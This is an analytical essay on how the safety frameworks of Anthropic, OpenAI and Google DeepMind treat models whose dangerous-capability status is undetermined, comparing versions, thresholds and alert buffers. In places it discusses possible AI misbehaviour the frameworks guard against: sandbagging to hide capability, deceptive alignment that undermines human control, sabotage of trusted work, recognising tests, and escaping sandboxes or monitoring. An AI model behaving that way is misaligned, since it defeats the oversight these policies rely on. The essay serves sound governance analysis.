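At first, Anthropic had no ASL-4 thresholds to check models against, and Version 2.0 described them only as "forthcoming". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) supplied two, one for a model that could substantially advance the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state and one for a model that could dramatically speed up AI progress. At the same time, Anthropic dropped its original promise to define each level's tests before reaching the level below. It had found that thresholds did not fall naturally into levels, so it would instead reconsider the whole list at every upgrade.

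If a model had failed the follow-up too, whether Anthropic could deploy it depended on which passage of version 2.2 applied. One required Anthropic to have "confirmed" that the model was sufficiently far from the next thresholds, while another required only that it had "conducted" the assessment. Under the stricter wording, Anthropic could not release a model that was undetermined at both thresholds under ASL-3. It could not simply move the model up to ASL-4 either, because it had said that it expected the higher thresholds to require ASL-4 but had never specified what ASL-4 contained. The default therefore led to defined safeguards at the first step but not at the second, where they would also be far more expensive.

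### Version 3.0: no default for undetermined models

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) drops the promise to act as though a threshold is passed and contains no equivalent. It also drops the four-part showing and the Capability Report. The company did not list the removal in its changelog, which calls the new version a comprehensive rewrite and refers readers to a separate post. None of the four later revisions has restored the clause, including Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July.

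Anthropic now lists the steps it plans to take regardless of its competitors separately from those it thinks every leading developer should take. It uses the second list to guide its planning and lobbying, but says it cannot commit to following it unilaterally. According to GovAI, every version 2 policy included the older commitment to pause when safeguards fell behind. The difference is greatest at the higher thresholds.

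| Capability | Version 2.2: what Anthropic expected to owe | Version 3.4: what Anthropic plans for itself | Version 3.4: what it recommends to all developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training make weapons | ASL-3 deployment and security standards | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams do not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe |
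| Helping well-resourced groups make novel weapons | ASL-4 deployment and security standards, not yet specified | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more kinds of use; policy proposals on the worst threats | The same kind of argument for stronger attackers, probably with security near RAND level 4 |
| Dramatically accelerating AI research | At least ASL-4 security, plus a case about misaligned goals | Security research, full logging of AI development, alignment assessments, externally reviewed reports | Security near RAND level 4, controls on insiders and evidence that models lack dangerous goals |

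The weapons thresholds also narrowed. Up to version 2.2 they covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but since version 3.0 they have covered only chemical and biological ones.

The direction of the default matters most in the row on AI research. Anthropic considers that threshold met if it "determines" that certain conditions hold, so a model whose status is undetermined stays below it. Two other commitments depend on the same determination. External review of a heavily redacted report is compulsory only if the report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded is past this threshold. The company also promises to delay development for safety if it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to produce one. If either point is in doubt, it is free to continue development. Under version 2.2, doubt about whether a model had passed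 the threshold would have placed it in the higher tier.

Since version 3.2, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the independent body that oversees Anthropic, has been able to request an external review whether or not the company has reached a finding. A model whose status is undetermined can therefore receive outside scrutiny, but this does not place it in a higher tier.

For known chemical and biological weapons, the loss of the clause has changed little so far. Anthropic presents its ASL-3 protections as a standing plan and promises to maintain equally robust measures over time. As long as these protections cover all of its capable models, there is no lower tier for a model that has not been shown to be above or below the threshold. However, the policy no longer specifies what Anthropic would have to show before releasing a model without them.

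Something like the old default also survives in the threshold for misaligned AI systems, which concerns models that might sabotage the work of the people relying on them. The threshold applies when it is "plausible" that a widely trusted system could carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe substantially more likely. A model whose capacity for sabotage is in doubt would usually meet that description, so the threshold's definition now provides the caution that the decision rule used to provide. Anthropic also recommends that developers make a strong case that no such sabotage will occur, which keeps the burden of argument on them. But its own plan for this threshold is to describe the risk and its monitoring in published reports. It expects to meet the recommended standard but declines to guarantee that it will.

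Those publications are the main replacement for the old procedure. Every three to six months, Anthropic issues a Risk Report on its deployed models and some internal ones. In each report, Anthropic describes the evidence about the models' capabilities and behaviour, the safeguards in place and the risk that remains, and explains whether it believes it has crossed a threshold and whether the benefits justify the risk. It also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous.

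Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how uncertainty enters this kind of argument. Its case on misalignment has eight main claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Later claims are that severe misalignment is unlikely and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic's listed limitations include that the models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes and may recognise tests more often than it expects.

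Under version 2.2, failure to support the claim about capability would have had a fixed consequence, whereas in a Risk Report the other claims can make up for it. This approach may describe the danger more accurately, since a capable model under good monitoring can be safer than a weaker, unmonitored one. A Risk Report also gives outsiders much more information than the label "ASL-3" did. But it sets no point at which doubt about one claim obliges Anthropic to act.

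### Anthropic's reasons and the replies to them

Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite was a collective action problem. Under the earlier policy, it had committed to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low, whatever other developers did. The company argued that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and responsible ones would lose the ability to do safety research and benefit the public. It conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

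This reasoning is strongest where the higher tier would stop a company's work, as Karnofsky thought protection against state-backed attackers might, and much weaker for a filter that the company already runs. Anthropic could have kept the default for ASL-3 and for the duty to seek external review, neither of which requires a pause, and made only the most expensive safeguards depend on what competitors do. The collective action problem concerns how much a company should do once a model is in the higher tier, and does not settle how to classify a model whose tier is undetermined.

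The version 2 policies also let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall level of risk, including from its own systems, and press the US government to regulate. A defender of the rewrite can answer that this exception was hard to use, because Anthropic had to know that a rival's model was past a threshold when it could not always tell this about its own. The objection is fair, but anyone who makes it also accepts that uncertainty about thresholds is normal, which is the situation a default exists to handle.

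Uncertainty was the other main theme. In its announcement, Anthropic wrote that it had learned about the policy's shortcomings as well as its benefits. *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*, a news summary, quotes the company as saying that its thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous" than expected. In the policy, Anthropic wrote that it could not yet specify in detail which evaluations would show that a model had passed a threshold, or which safeguards would then be enough.

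This is only a half-convincing reason for dropping the clause. The clause required Anthropic to notice when it could no longer argue that a model was below a threshold, which is easier than recognising the moment when the model passed it. Collman, Rogero and Brewer's point about estimates also applies here, because a developer that can't measure a risk still has to choose a tier. The argument is stronger for safeguards. If nobody knows what ASL-4 should contain, a promise to default to it could become a promise to stop, and Anthropic had already failed to fill in that tier under version 2.2.

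The new approach asks developers for strong arguments instead of fixed controls. Anthropic acknowledges the drawback that companies may differ greatly in what they consider a good risk assessment. It would prefer that third parties decide which developers must make such arguments and whether the arguments are adequate. Until third parties have that power, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve the company's own reports.

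Some critics reject the premise that Anthropic is mainly responding to a race that others are running. In November 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, and its chair Max Tegmark attacked the company for racing towards AI that can build itself, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). If they are right, Anthropic helps create the competitive pressure it cites as its reason for not binding itself. Anthropic can reply that the race would continue without it. How much slower the race would be is an empirical question that can't be settled by reading the policy.

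### The thresholds after the rewrite

Without a default, the exact definition of a threshold matters more. A vague or demanding definition leaves it unclear whether many models have passed the threshold. Under version 2.2, Anthropic moved those models to the higher tier, so its own vagueness subjected it to stricter requirements. Since version 3.0, it has mostly left them where they were.

In May 2026, version 3.3 revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Under version 3.0, a model reached the threshold if it could significantly help groups such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing to develop weapons capable of far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Under the new wording, a model reaches it if it can replace the human expertise whose scarcity now prevents such groups from developing new weapons. Anthropic's example is a team with millions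 of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. The model reaches the threshold if it lets the team do work, from designing the agent to spreading it, that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

The revised threshold covers more weapons, because a weapon now only has to threaten harm comparable to COVID-19. But it requires more of the model, which must replace a specialist across the whole task, where significant help was once enough. A model that speeds up the design of an agent but is useless for dispersing it might have met the old description and would probably not meet the new one. A developer could also rule out such a model by showing that it fails at a single essential stage. Anthropic said that the change better tracks the threat it is concerned about, and the comparison with a specialist gives testers something definite to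 measure. Whether the threshold became more or less cautious overall depends on which kind of model is developed first.

The threshold for AI research moved further. In version 2.2, it was a model that could do the job of an entry-level researcher. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic reported that this capability was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Version 3.0 raised the threshold to the work of large, top-tier research teams, which is much easier to stay below for now. The sabotage threshold covers part of the gap, because the old requirement mostly concerned misaligned models inside the company.

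Anthropic has revised the new threshold twice. Under version 3.4, a model can reach it by substituting for all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold can also be reached if the rate of AI progress doubles. If a normal year brings a ninefold increase in effective scale, a year at double the rate brings two such increases, or 81-fold. The doubling qualifies if automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it, so doubt about the cause counts towards crossing the threshold, but doubt about whether the rate has doubled does not. In July the company added that the threshold would not be crossed if AI greatly sped up research while other factors slowed it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. It admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

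Since version 3.1 of its policy, Anthropic has stated explicitly that it may pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate, even if the policy doesn't require it. In November 2026, Techkoll relayed a *Financial Times* report that the company had activated part of the policy. Later that month, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its chief executive, Amodei, announced the pause in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which includes a section on the company's voluntary actions. Because the pause is voluntary, Anthropic can end it without first showing that the models are below a threshold or that the safeguards for a higher tier are in place.

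## OpenAI: thresholds declared by judgement

Neither of the two published versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the "Beta" of December 2023 and version 2 of April 2025, contains a default-to-higher-tier clause. Under both, a group of company leaders weighs the evidence and advises on whether a model has reached a threshold, but has no rule for what to conclude when the evidence is inconclusive.

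### The Beta framework of December 2023

OpenAI (2023) graded its models on four risks: cyberattack; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and autonomy, which included the ability to survive and to do AI research without human help. The grades were low, medium, high and critical. For each risk, a model got one grade without its safeguards and another with them.

The grade without safeguards determined how strong OpenAI's security had to be. With safeguards, a model had to be graded medium or below for OpenAI to deploy it, and high or below for OpenAI to continue developing it. For example, a model that could help a biology student make a weapon was graded high, but OpenAI could deploy it if safeguards lowered the grade to medium by limiting its useful help to people who were already experts.

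OpenAI planned to test the "worst known case", including versions of a model that it had fine-tuned for a particular misuse and left without safeguards. It would repeat the tests as often as needed to catch any significant change, including whenever effective compute more than doubled. Anthropic's first policy allowed a fourfold increase between tests, but also set a sixfold buffer. OpenAI set no buffer and did not have to treat a model just below a level as though it had reached that level. If a model became dangerous at 100 units of effective compute and OpenAI tested it at 99, OpenAI would correctly grade it as safe, and the doubling rule would not require another test until it passed 198.

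Forecasts partly made up for the missing buffer. OpenAI's duties to strengthen security and hold back deployment applied if it reached a level or expected to reach it, so a forecast could start the work early. But the deadline for finishing that work was when the model actually reached the level, so a company uncertain whether its model was at the high level couldn't tell whether the deadline had passed.

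The Beta's section on "unknown unknowns" concerned kinds of catastrophe that nobody had yet identified. OpenAI gave no instruction on how to grade a model with mixed results on a known risk. It also wrote that its approach would "err on the side of safety", meaning that a rise in any one risk would be enough to trigger its commitments.

One deployment rule, which allowed OpenAI to release only models graded medium or below, could have worked as a partial default because it ruled out releasing a model with no grade. But OpenAI then restated the rule as a duty to hold back models that had reached high or that it expected to reach high, which might not cover an ungraded model. Even the original, stricter wording would have allowed OpenAI to release a model it had graded medium on weak evidence.

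The Beta put the burden of proof on OpenAI in one place, which concerned a model's behaviour rather than its capabilities. To guard against critical risk, the company needed "dependable evidence" that a model would not begin critical-level tasks unless someone explicitly told it to.

### Version 2: from test scores to a finding

In April 2025 OpenAI dropped the Low and Medium grades, which it said had played no operational role, and kept High and Critical as thresholds. It also stopped grading models a second time with their safeguards on, an approach it called "flawed", and now assesses each safeguard separately.

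The process begins with Scalable Evaluations, automated tests that OpenAI can run on every model the framework covers. Each test has an indicative threshold, a score set in advance to show that the model may have reached a capability threshold. It works like an alert threshold, but OpenAI does not commit to setting it any particular distance below the capability threshold.

OpenAI wants these tests to have high recall and high precision. Recall is the share of dangerous models that a test flags, and precision is the share of flagged models that are dangerous. The weaker test in the earlier worked example had a recall of 80% and a precision of 31%. Recall matters more when interpreting a result that doesn't flag a model, but the framework sets no minimum for either measure.

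Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report, with any observations that affect how to read them, and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of OpenAI leaders from across the company. OpenAI lists three things the group can do next:

- It can determine that the model has crossed the threshold and recommend the corresponding safeguards.
- It can determine that the model has not crossed, if the scores stayed below the indicative thresholds, and recommend no further action.
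- It can ask for a "deep dive" to gather more evidence, such as attempts by human experts to draw out dangerous help, a laboratory study or an evaluation by outsiders.

The group's recommendations go to OpenAI's leadership for a final decision. A finding that a model has crossed a threshold reflects "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, including how sound the tests were. Judgement is useful here because a fixed passing score would bind the company to the result of a bad test. A person can discount a high score if the answers had leaked into the training data, or distrust a low one if the scaffold kept crashing. But the company could also use judgement to excuse an unwelcome result, and outsiders would find it hard to tell when it had.

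A score above an indicative threshold limits the group's choices slightly. OpenAI says the group can make a "not crossed" finding when scores stay below the indicative thresholds, so on a strict reading the group must order a deep dive before it can clear a flagged model. But OpenAI does not specify what happens if the deep dive is also inconclusive. The group can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for more research. OpenAI also does not require a pause in the meantime, because it requires High safeguards only for models that reach the threshold. Anthropic's first policy, by contrast, required a pause in training in this situation if the next level's protections weren't ready.

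The three options are only examples, so the group can also recommend a precautionary classification. OpenAI has since treated models as High without finding that they met the High threshold. The framework permits precautionary classification but does not require it.

Once a model has crossed a threshold, the group reviews a Safeguards Report and recommends deployment if it is "confident" that the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. If it isn't confident, it can ask for more tests or stronger protections. OpenAI therefore needs confidence in its safeguards before it releases a High model, but it can release a model without those safeguards even if it isn't confident that the model is below High. This is hard to justify, since a mistake at either stage could put a dangerous model in public use without adequate protection.

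Even the requirement for confidence is loose. OpenAI's announcement of version 2, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), promised stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. The critical review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the new version clearer about how evaluations and safeguards fit together, but objected that the sections on safeguards generally set no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". An appendix to version 2 supports this objection, since it suggests measures such as the time OpenAI takes to block a newly discovered way around its filters but sets no maximum for that time.

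### How the thresholds changed

Version 2 also rewrote the thresholds themselves.

| Threshold | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons, High | Helps people with basic training create a threat, or enables an expert to develop a novel one | Helps people with basic training create a known threat |
| Cyberattack, Critical | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity across all software projects, or devises and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets | Finds and exploits such flaws in many hardened critical systems, or devises and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets |
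| AI research, Critical | Does AI research fully autonomously, for example by finding and confirming a way to double computing efficiency | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

Under the older cyberattack wording, testers could rule out the first route by finding one program the model couldn't break into, but they could hardly ever have shown that a model had met it. The newer wording is more cautious because a model can reach the threshold without breaking into everything, but it doesn't define how many systems count as "many". A model that breaks into three out of ten hardened systems clearly fell short of the old description but arguably meets the new one. The change therefore leaves more models with an undetermined status, and the framework has no rule for them.

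OpenAI may be late to confirm that it has crossed its threshold for AI research. One way to cross it is to produce new generations of models faster, for example one every four weeks, and sustain that pace for "several months". OpenAI calls this a "lagging indicator". If "several months" means three, OpenAI would have produced about three new generations before it could confirm the crossing this way. The other indicator, a superhuman research scientist, is meant to give earlier notice, but OpenAI's staff may well disagree about whether they have one. Under a default-to-higher-tier clause, OpenAI would have to act as soon as it could no longer rule out that the faster pace would last.

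OpenAI dropped persuasion from the tracked risks, so it has no persuasion threshold to rule out, however persuasive its models become. It argued that persuasion did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, another critical review, called this argument "entirely unpersuasive" and pointed to the old critical level, at which a model could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. The review accepted that society also needs to respond to persuasion, but not that this relieved OpenAI of responsibility.

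### The provisions nearest to a default

OpenAI regards its test results as a lower bound and says it incorporates this uncertainty into its assessments, but it doesn't explain how. The Safety Advisory Group could respond by lowering an indicative threshold, ordering a deep dive, or noting the problem and clearing the model.

OpenAI also promises to start work early on safeguards for a model that "appears likely" to cross a threshold. But a company could reasonably decide that a model with a 31% chance of being past the threshold, like the flagged model in the worked example, is not likely to cross it.

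The provision on sandbagging comes closer to a default, because it lets OpenAI replace a doubtful score with a conservative upper bound and so judge a model by the most it might be able to do. Suppose a model scores 45% on a test with an indicative threshold of 60%, and the testers think it could be hiding up to 20 percentage points. Its upper bound is 65%, so they would treat it as having crossed the indicative threshold. The Safety Advisory Group would still have to decide whether the model had crossed the capability threshold. OpenAI could apply the same method to weak scaffolds or too few attempts, which also hide ability, but it proposes the method only for sandbagging.

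OpenAI requires additional safeguards during development for models that have reached the Critical threshold and for models it forecasts will reach it. The forecast requirement is stronger than the promise to start work, but it applies only if OpenAI predicts that a model will reach the threshold, and OpenAI may be as unsure about that prediction as about the model's current abilities. If automated tests suggest that a model may already be Critical, the Safety Advisory Group has discretion over when to request a deep dive.

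The wording closest to a default appears in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, the companion document of May 2026. Its upper two tiers for biological weapons and cyberattack closely follow the descriptions of High and Critical. In the document, OpenAI commits to including "appropriate safety margins" when it decides whether to accept a risk. As an example, OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had.

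That sentence describes what OpenAI has done in the past. It doesn't commit the company to doing the same next time or specify how large the margins should be. Still, the sentence appears in the framework that California's SB 53 obliges OpenAI to follow, and a regulator could argue that the example shows what OpenAI means by an appropriate margin. OpenAI could reply that it wrote "for example", and that the same document leaves findings in both directions to holistic judgement. OpenAI's reading seems better, though the company would have some difficulty defending its margins as appropriate if it abandoned the practice without explanation.

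When OpenAI (2026) announced the companion document, it said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The companion document therefore did not add the missing clause to the main policy.

### What High and Critical require

Defaulting to the High tier brings different requirements for each of the three tracked risks. Every High model needs security controls that meet OpenAI's High standard, which include strict access limits, constant monitoring and independent audits. Models rated High for biological or cyber risk also need safeguards against misuse before external deployment. A model rated High for cyber risk needs further safeguards against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal use, because it might break through the sandboxes and monitoring that OpenAI uses to control it. A model rated High only for AI research needs just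 the security controls.

For a Critical model, safeguards must sufficiently minimise the risk during development too, but OpenAI had not worked out what those safeguards would be when it published version 2. For each of the three risks, the framework therefore requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

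OpenAI can satisfy that instruction by specifying the safeguards, which is easier than building them. But it would still have a separate duty to minimise the risk during development, so a written standard alone would not be enough to resume work. The 2023 Beta's limits on development exempted work that made a model safer. The 2025 instruction has no such exemption, so it is stricter in that respect.

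Combining this instruction with a default would have required OpenAI to stop development whenever it could not rule out that a model was Critical, unless it had already specified the safeguards. The cost argument for a default is weakest for a tier that stops work, but it remains strong for High, where OpenAI can reuse most safeguards from one model to the next. OpenAI could have adopted a default for High and kept using judgement for Critical.

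OpenAI did not expect to need the 2025 version of the halt instruction. It wrote that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework again before it had one. But in September 2026, it designated Astra as Critical without having updated the framework.

### The marginal-risk clause

OpenAI's marginal-risk clause also lets it lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protections. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then adjust its requirements for that capability if doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, if it publicly acknowledges the change, and if its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's. It must also share information to support that last claim.

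The reasoning is that safeguards on one model prevent less harm when an attacker can use another model without them. If the safeguards in the worked example prevented only 10 units of harm instead of 100 because a competitor's model was unguarded, the probability needed to justify them would rise from 1% to 10%. The flagged model, at 31%, would still need the safeguards, but the model at 2.7% after a clean result would not.

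A competitor's release can change the safeguards OpenAI must apply to a model but not whether the model is rated High, because OpenAI measures biological uplift against a fixed 2021 baseline. Under the clause, if OpenAI can't confirm what the competitor has released, it keeps its own safeguards as they are. OpenAI therefore requires firm evidence before it relaxes a safeguard, but not before it decides that a model doesn't need one.

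The condition that OpenAI stay more protective than the competitor is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it may only slow one. If several developers adopted similar clauses, each could lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful company and argue that its own adjustment made little difference to total risk. The requirement to announce the change is a more useful check, because critics could see the adjustments accumulate. However, the Safety Advisory Group also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models in its ordinary review of safeguards. OpenAI does not attach the same conditions to that review, so competitors' behaviour could affect a decision without any announcement.

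### The rewrite announced in August 2026

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to bring its monitoring, alignment and security measures together across training and deployment, and it intended to involve outside organisations. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that the company was already rewriting the document because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds and most of the text dated from 2023. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) gave a similar account. However, the indicative thresholds, the Safety Advisory Group's three options and the current version of the halt instruction all date from 2025, so the age of the text is only part of the problem.

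The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI replied that the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Under the Beta, this team ran the evaluations and wrote monthly reports for the company's leaders and board. A policy that depends on judgement could be weakened by losing these staff, because it has no fixed rule to apply in their absence.

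OpenAI had apparently not published a new version of the framework by early December, but it had described parts of its new approach. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. The company was working on a framework to codify this. Ideally, the documents would amount to full safety cases, though OpenAI called that standard aspirational. This requirement would put the burden of proof on the developer during training, whereas version 2 requires safeguards against misuse or misalignment at that stage only for Critical models.

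Some of OpenAI's new operating rules already favour caution when there is doubt. Under the monitoring system it described in August, a likely breach of a critical security boundary alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This rule has most of the parts of a default clause: a trigger, a standard of proof, a deadline and a consequence. However, it applies to what a model is doing at a particular moment, not to the model's tier.

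In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for research, internal use and public release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds through a central control system, and the output also stops if that system fails. Before moving to the next stage, a model must pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence falls short of the required standard, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release. Unlike version 2, this makes insufficient evidence a reason to hold a model back. To turn it into a default-to-higher-tier clause, OpenAI would have to make holding the model back compulsory and apply the rule to evidence about whether a model has reached High or Critical.

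## Google DeepMind: alert thresholds and response plans

Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each of its CCLs. Since its first framework in May 2024, it has promised to respond when a model reaches that threshold, even without proof that the model has reached the CCL. The promise therefore covers some models whose CCL status is undetermined. How much protection these models get depends on what the response must include, and the company has made that less definite over four versions of the framework.

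### The alarm and the safety buffer

Google DeepMind sets the alert thresholds for what it calls early warning evaluations to flag a model that might reach a Critical Capability Level (CCL) before the next round of testing. The safety buffer between the alert threshold and the CCL therefore has to be at least as large as the model's improvement between rounds.

Google DeepMind (2024) aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. If a CCL lies at 600 units of effective compute and the alert threshold at 100, a model at 99 units would not trigger the alert and would next be tested at 594, just below the CCL. With the threshold at 150, a model at 149 could go untested until 894, well past the CCL. Anthropic's first policy left a larger margin between its buffer and its testing interval. Google DeepMind promised an "adequate"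 buffer without specifying its size.

Google DeepMind dropped the sixfold interval in February 2025, and since September 2025 it has tied its assessments mainly to the release of new models and materially improved versions. The buffer must therefore cover an unknown amount of improvement between assessments. If progress is too fast for the buffer, the company may test more often or adjust the alert. But its 2026 glossary describes alerts as thresholds set "marginally earlier" than the CCLs, and a buffer that small is enough only if models improve slowly or the company tests them often.

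Under version 3.1, an alert can also draw on expert assessments and other information. This makes the process less vulnerable to a flawed test, but also less automatic, because someone has to decide whether an alert has been triggered.

### What an alert requires

| Version | After an alert | If safeguards are not ready or not sufficient | If the model seems far from the CCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (May 2024) | Write a response plan | Put deployment or development on hold, or add protocols such as more precise tests | No separate rule |
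| 2.0 (February 2025) | Assess how close the model is to the CCL and what risk it poses, then write and apply a response plan | The plan may include a hold | The plan may add further assessments |
| 3.0 (September 2025) | As in 2.0 | No rule at this stage | The plan may add further assessments |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | As in 2.0 | No rule at this stage | The plan may change the alert threshold |

Version 1.0 let the company choose between a hold and extra protocols, but either had to "ensure" that no model would reach a CCL without appropriate security and that the company would not deploy a model at a CCL without appropriate deployment safeguards. A more precise test can ensure this only if it shows that the model is still below the CCL. If that test is also inconclusive, the company is left with the hold. In another passage, Google DeepMind said it would "apply appropriate mitigations to models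 that reach evaluation thresholds", which ties the safeguards to the alert itself. Together, these passages come close to a default for any model past an alert.

The alert thresholds and response plans had little time to take effect. Google DeepMind aimed to implement the framework by early 2025 and replaced it on 4 February that year. The company had also not yet matched its graded levels of safeguards to particular CCLs, so nobody outside it could say what "appropriate" would have meant for a given model.

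Google DeepMind (2025) made a hold optional when the company judged that readily available safeguards might not be sufficient for a flagged model. Its response plan "may involve" a hold until it could apply adequate ones. An internal governance body had to approve the plan, but the framework did not specify what that body should decide when the evidence was unclear.

The same version did contain something very like a default-to-higher-tier clause for one risk, deceptive alignment, in which a model purposely undermines human control. Google DeepMind expected developers to make a safety case arguing either that the model was incapable of substantially undermining control or that automated monitoring of its reasoning would catch any attempt. Once neither argument held, the model was "deemed to have reached" the higher of the two CCLs for this risk, even without proof that it had.

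But Google DeepMind had no safeguards for that threshold, and listed them as "future work". Anthropic's default had the same weakness at ASL-4. The deceptive alignment section also described an approach that the company expected to take, so it was not quite a commitment. The next version dropped the clause.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind removed the sentence about putting deployment or development on hold from its framework. It also added rules that require adequate safeguards before the release of a model that has reached a CCL. For such a model, these rules are arguably firmer than a response plan that "may" include a hold. For a model that has reached an alert threshold but may or may not have reached the CCL, the revised framework no longer explicitly mentions a hold.

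Before version 3.1, the framework suggested more assessment for models that seemed far from the CCL. Under version 3.1, if the company judges that the risks remain acceptable and the model remains "distant" from the CCL, its response plan may include updating the alert threshold to keep the buffer appropriate. For a model that has already passed the threshold, this presumably means raising it.

A good reason to allow this is that a test may turn out to be too easy, so that every new model triggers the alert even though none can do the dangerous task. Staff would learn nothing useful from such an alert and may start to ignore it.

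A mistaken judgement about one model then affects the next. Suppose the alert is a score of 60, the company believes that the CCL corresponds to about 90, and a new model scores 65. The company judges the model to be far from the CCL and raises the alert to 80. The next model scores 78, so there is no alert and no duty to investigate. If the CCL actually corresponds to 75, this model has passed it unnoticed, whereas it would have triggered the old alert. The company could reduce this danger by requiring a harder test before it raises an alert, or by publishing each change with its reasons, but Version 3.1 requires neither.

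### No branch for models in between

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added rules for when it considers a model's risk acceptable. The rules start from an estimate of the danger a model would pose without safeguards, which the company now calls an inherent risk assessment. They originally introduced the conditions on safeguards with "for example", but the company deleted that phrase in April 2026, which made the conditions firmer.

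If this assessment indicates that the model has reached no CCL or TCL, the company deems the risk acceptable for further development and deployment. If it indicates that the model has reached a level, the company must also judge that its safeguards are adequate. The details vary between misuse, AI research and the lower TCLs, but each of these branches requires a finding that the model has reached a level, and there is no branch for cases where the company can't tell.

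A cautious reader could argue that this gap protects the public. A model whose capabilities testers haven't determined fits neither branch, so nobody has found its risk acceptable and the company should not release it. The company's reason for accepting a model below every level supports this argument. Such a model "should not possess the capabilities" needed to contribute substantially to serious harm, and testers can't say that about an undetermined model.

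However, Google DeepMind does not say that it will hold back every model until it has assigned the model to a branch. It requires internal approval of the remaining risk before an external release, but for misuse this rule applies only to models that have reached a CCL or TCL. "Indicates" is also a weak word. If tests fail to show that a model has reached the CCL, staff could reasonably say they indicate that it hasn't. The model would then get the lower tier's treatment, and it would be hard to accuse the company of breaking its rules.

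The framework exempts small releases from full assessment only if the company finds that the remaining risk would be acceptable "even if" the model had reached a capability level. The company makes no similar worst-case assumption for a general release after inconclusive tests.

### A partial default, or a default to further judgement

The alert is arguably a partial default to the higher tier, because it requires a response before anyone has found that the model is past the CCL. Google DeepMind must assess how close the model is, then draw up and apply a plan, and it expects safeguards to be central to most plans. It also can't raise the alert threshold unless it can judge that the model is distant from the CCL.

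The case against is that the company can respond without adding any safeguards. The framework describes only what "most" plans involve, which leaves room for others, and it sets no deadline and no standard for choosing between plans. The glossary in version 3.1 describes response plans as preparation for "future models reaching a CCL", which suggests that a plan may do little about the model that reached the alert threshold.

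Suppose an alert goes off and the company can't establish whether the model has reached the CCL. It writes a plan to run more tests and releases the model with its ordinary safeguards while they continue. This would have broken a promise in version 1.0, because the company would not have ensured that a model at a CCL had the right safeguards. It is hard to find a sentence in version 3.1 that this would clearly break. The current framework is therefore better described as a default to further judgement. This has some value because the company must look closely at a worrying model and may well choose the stronger safeguards, but it can also decide that the evidence is too weak to justify them.

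Google DeepMind could probably adopt a stricter rule for misuse without much difficulty. Moving a model to a higher tier would require the company to apply and test deployment safeguards, then write a safety case. It would also require security at level 2+, but the company says its overall security may commonly exceed the levels it recommends. It can also accept weaker security if this matches what other developers apply to similar models. None of this would normally stop its work, so the objection that a default is too burdensome is fairly weak here.

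It is stronger for the CCL on fully automated AI research. Google DeepMind recommends RAND level 4 for that CCL, which may substantially hinder innovation, and stresses that the whole field would have to adopt it. The company also says that it cannot always anticipate the right safeguards for models beyond the current frontier, and may choose them only when a model reaches a level. A default would then commit it to safeguards it had not yet chosen. It would be sensible to choose them earlier where possible, which is easier for weapons and hacking than for automated research.

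### What Tracked Capability Levels change

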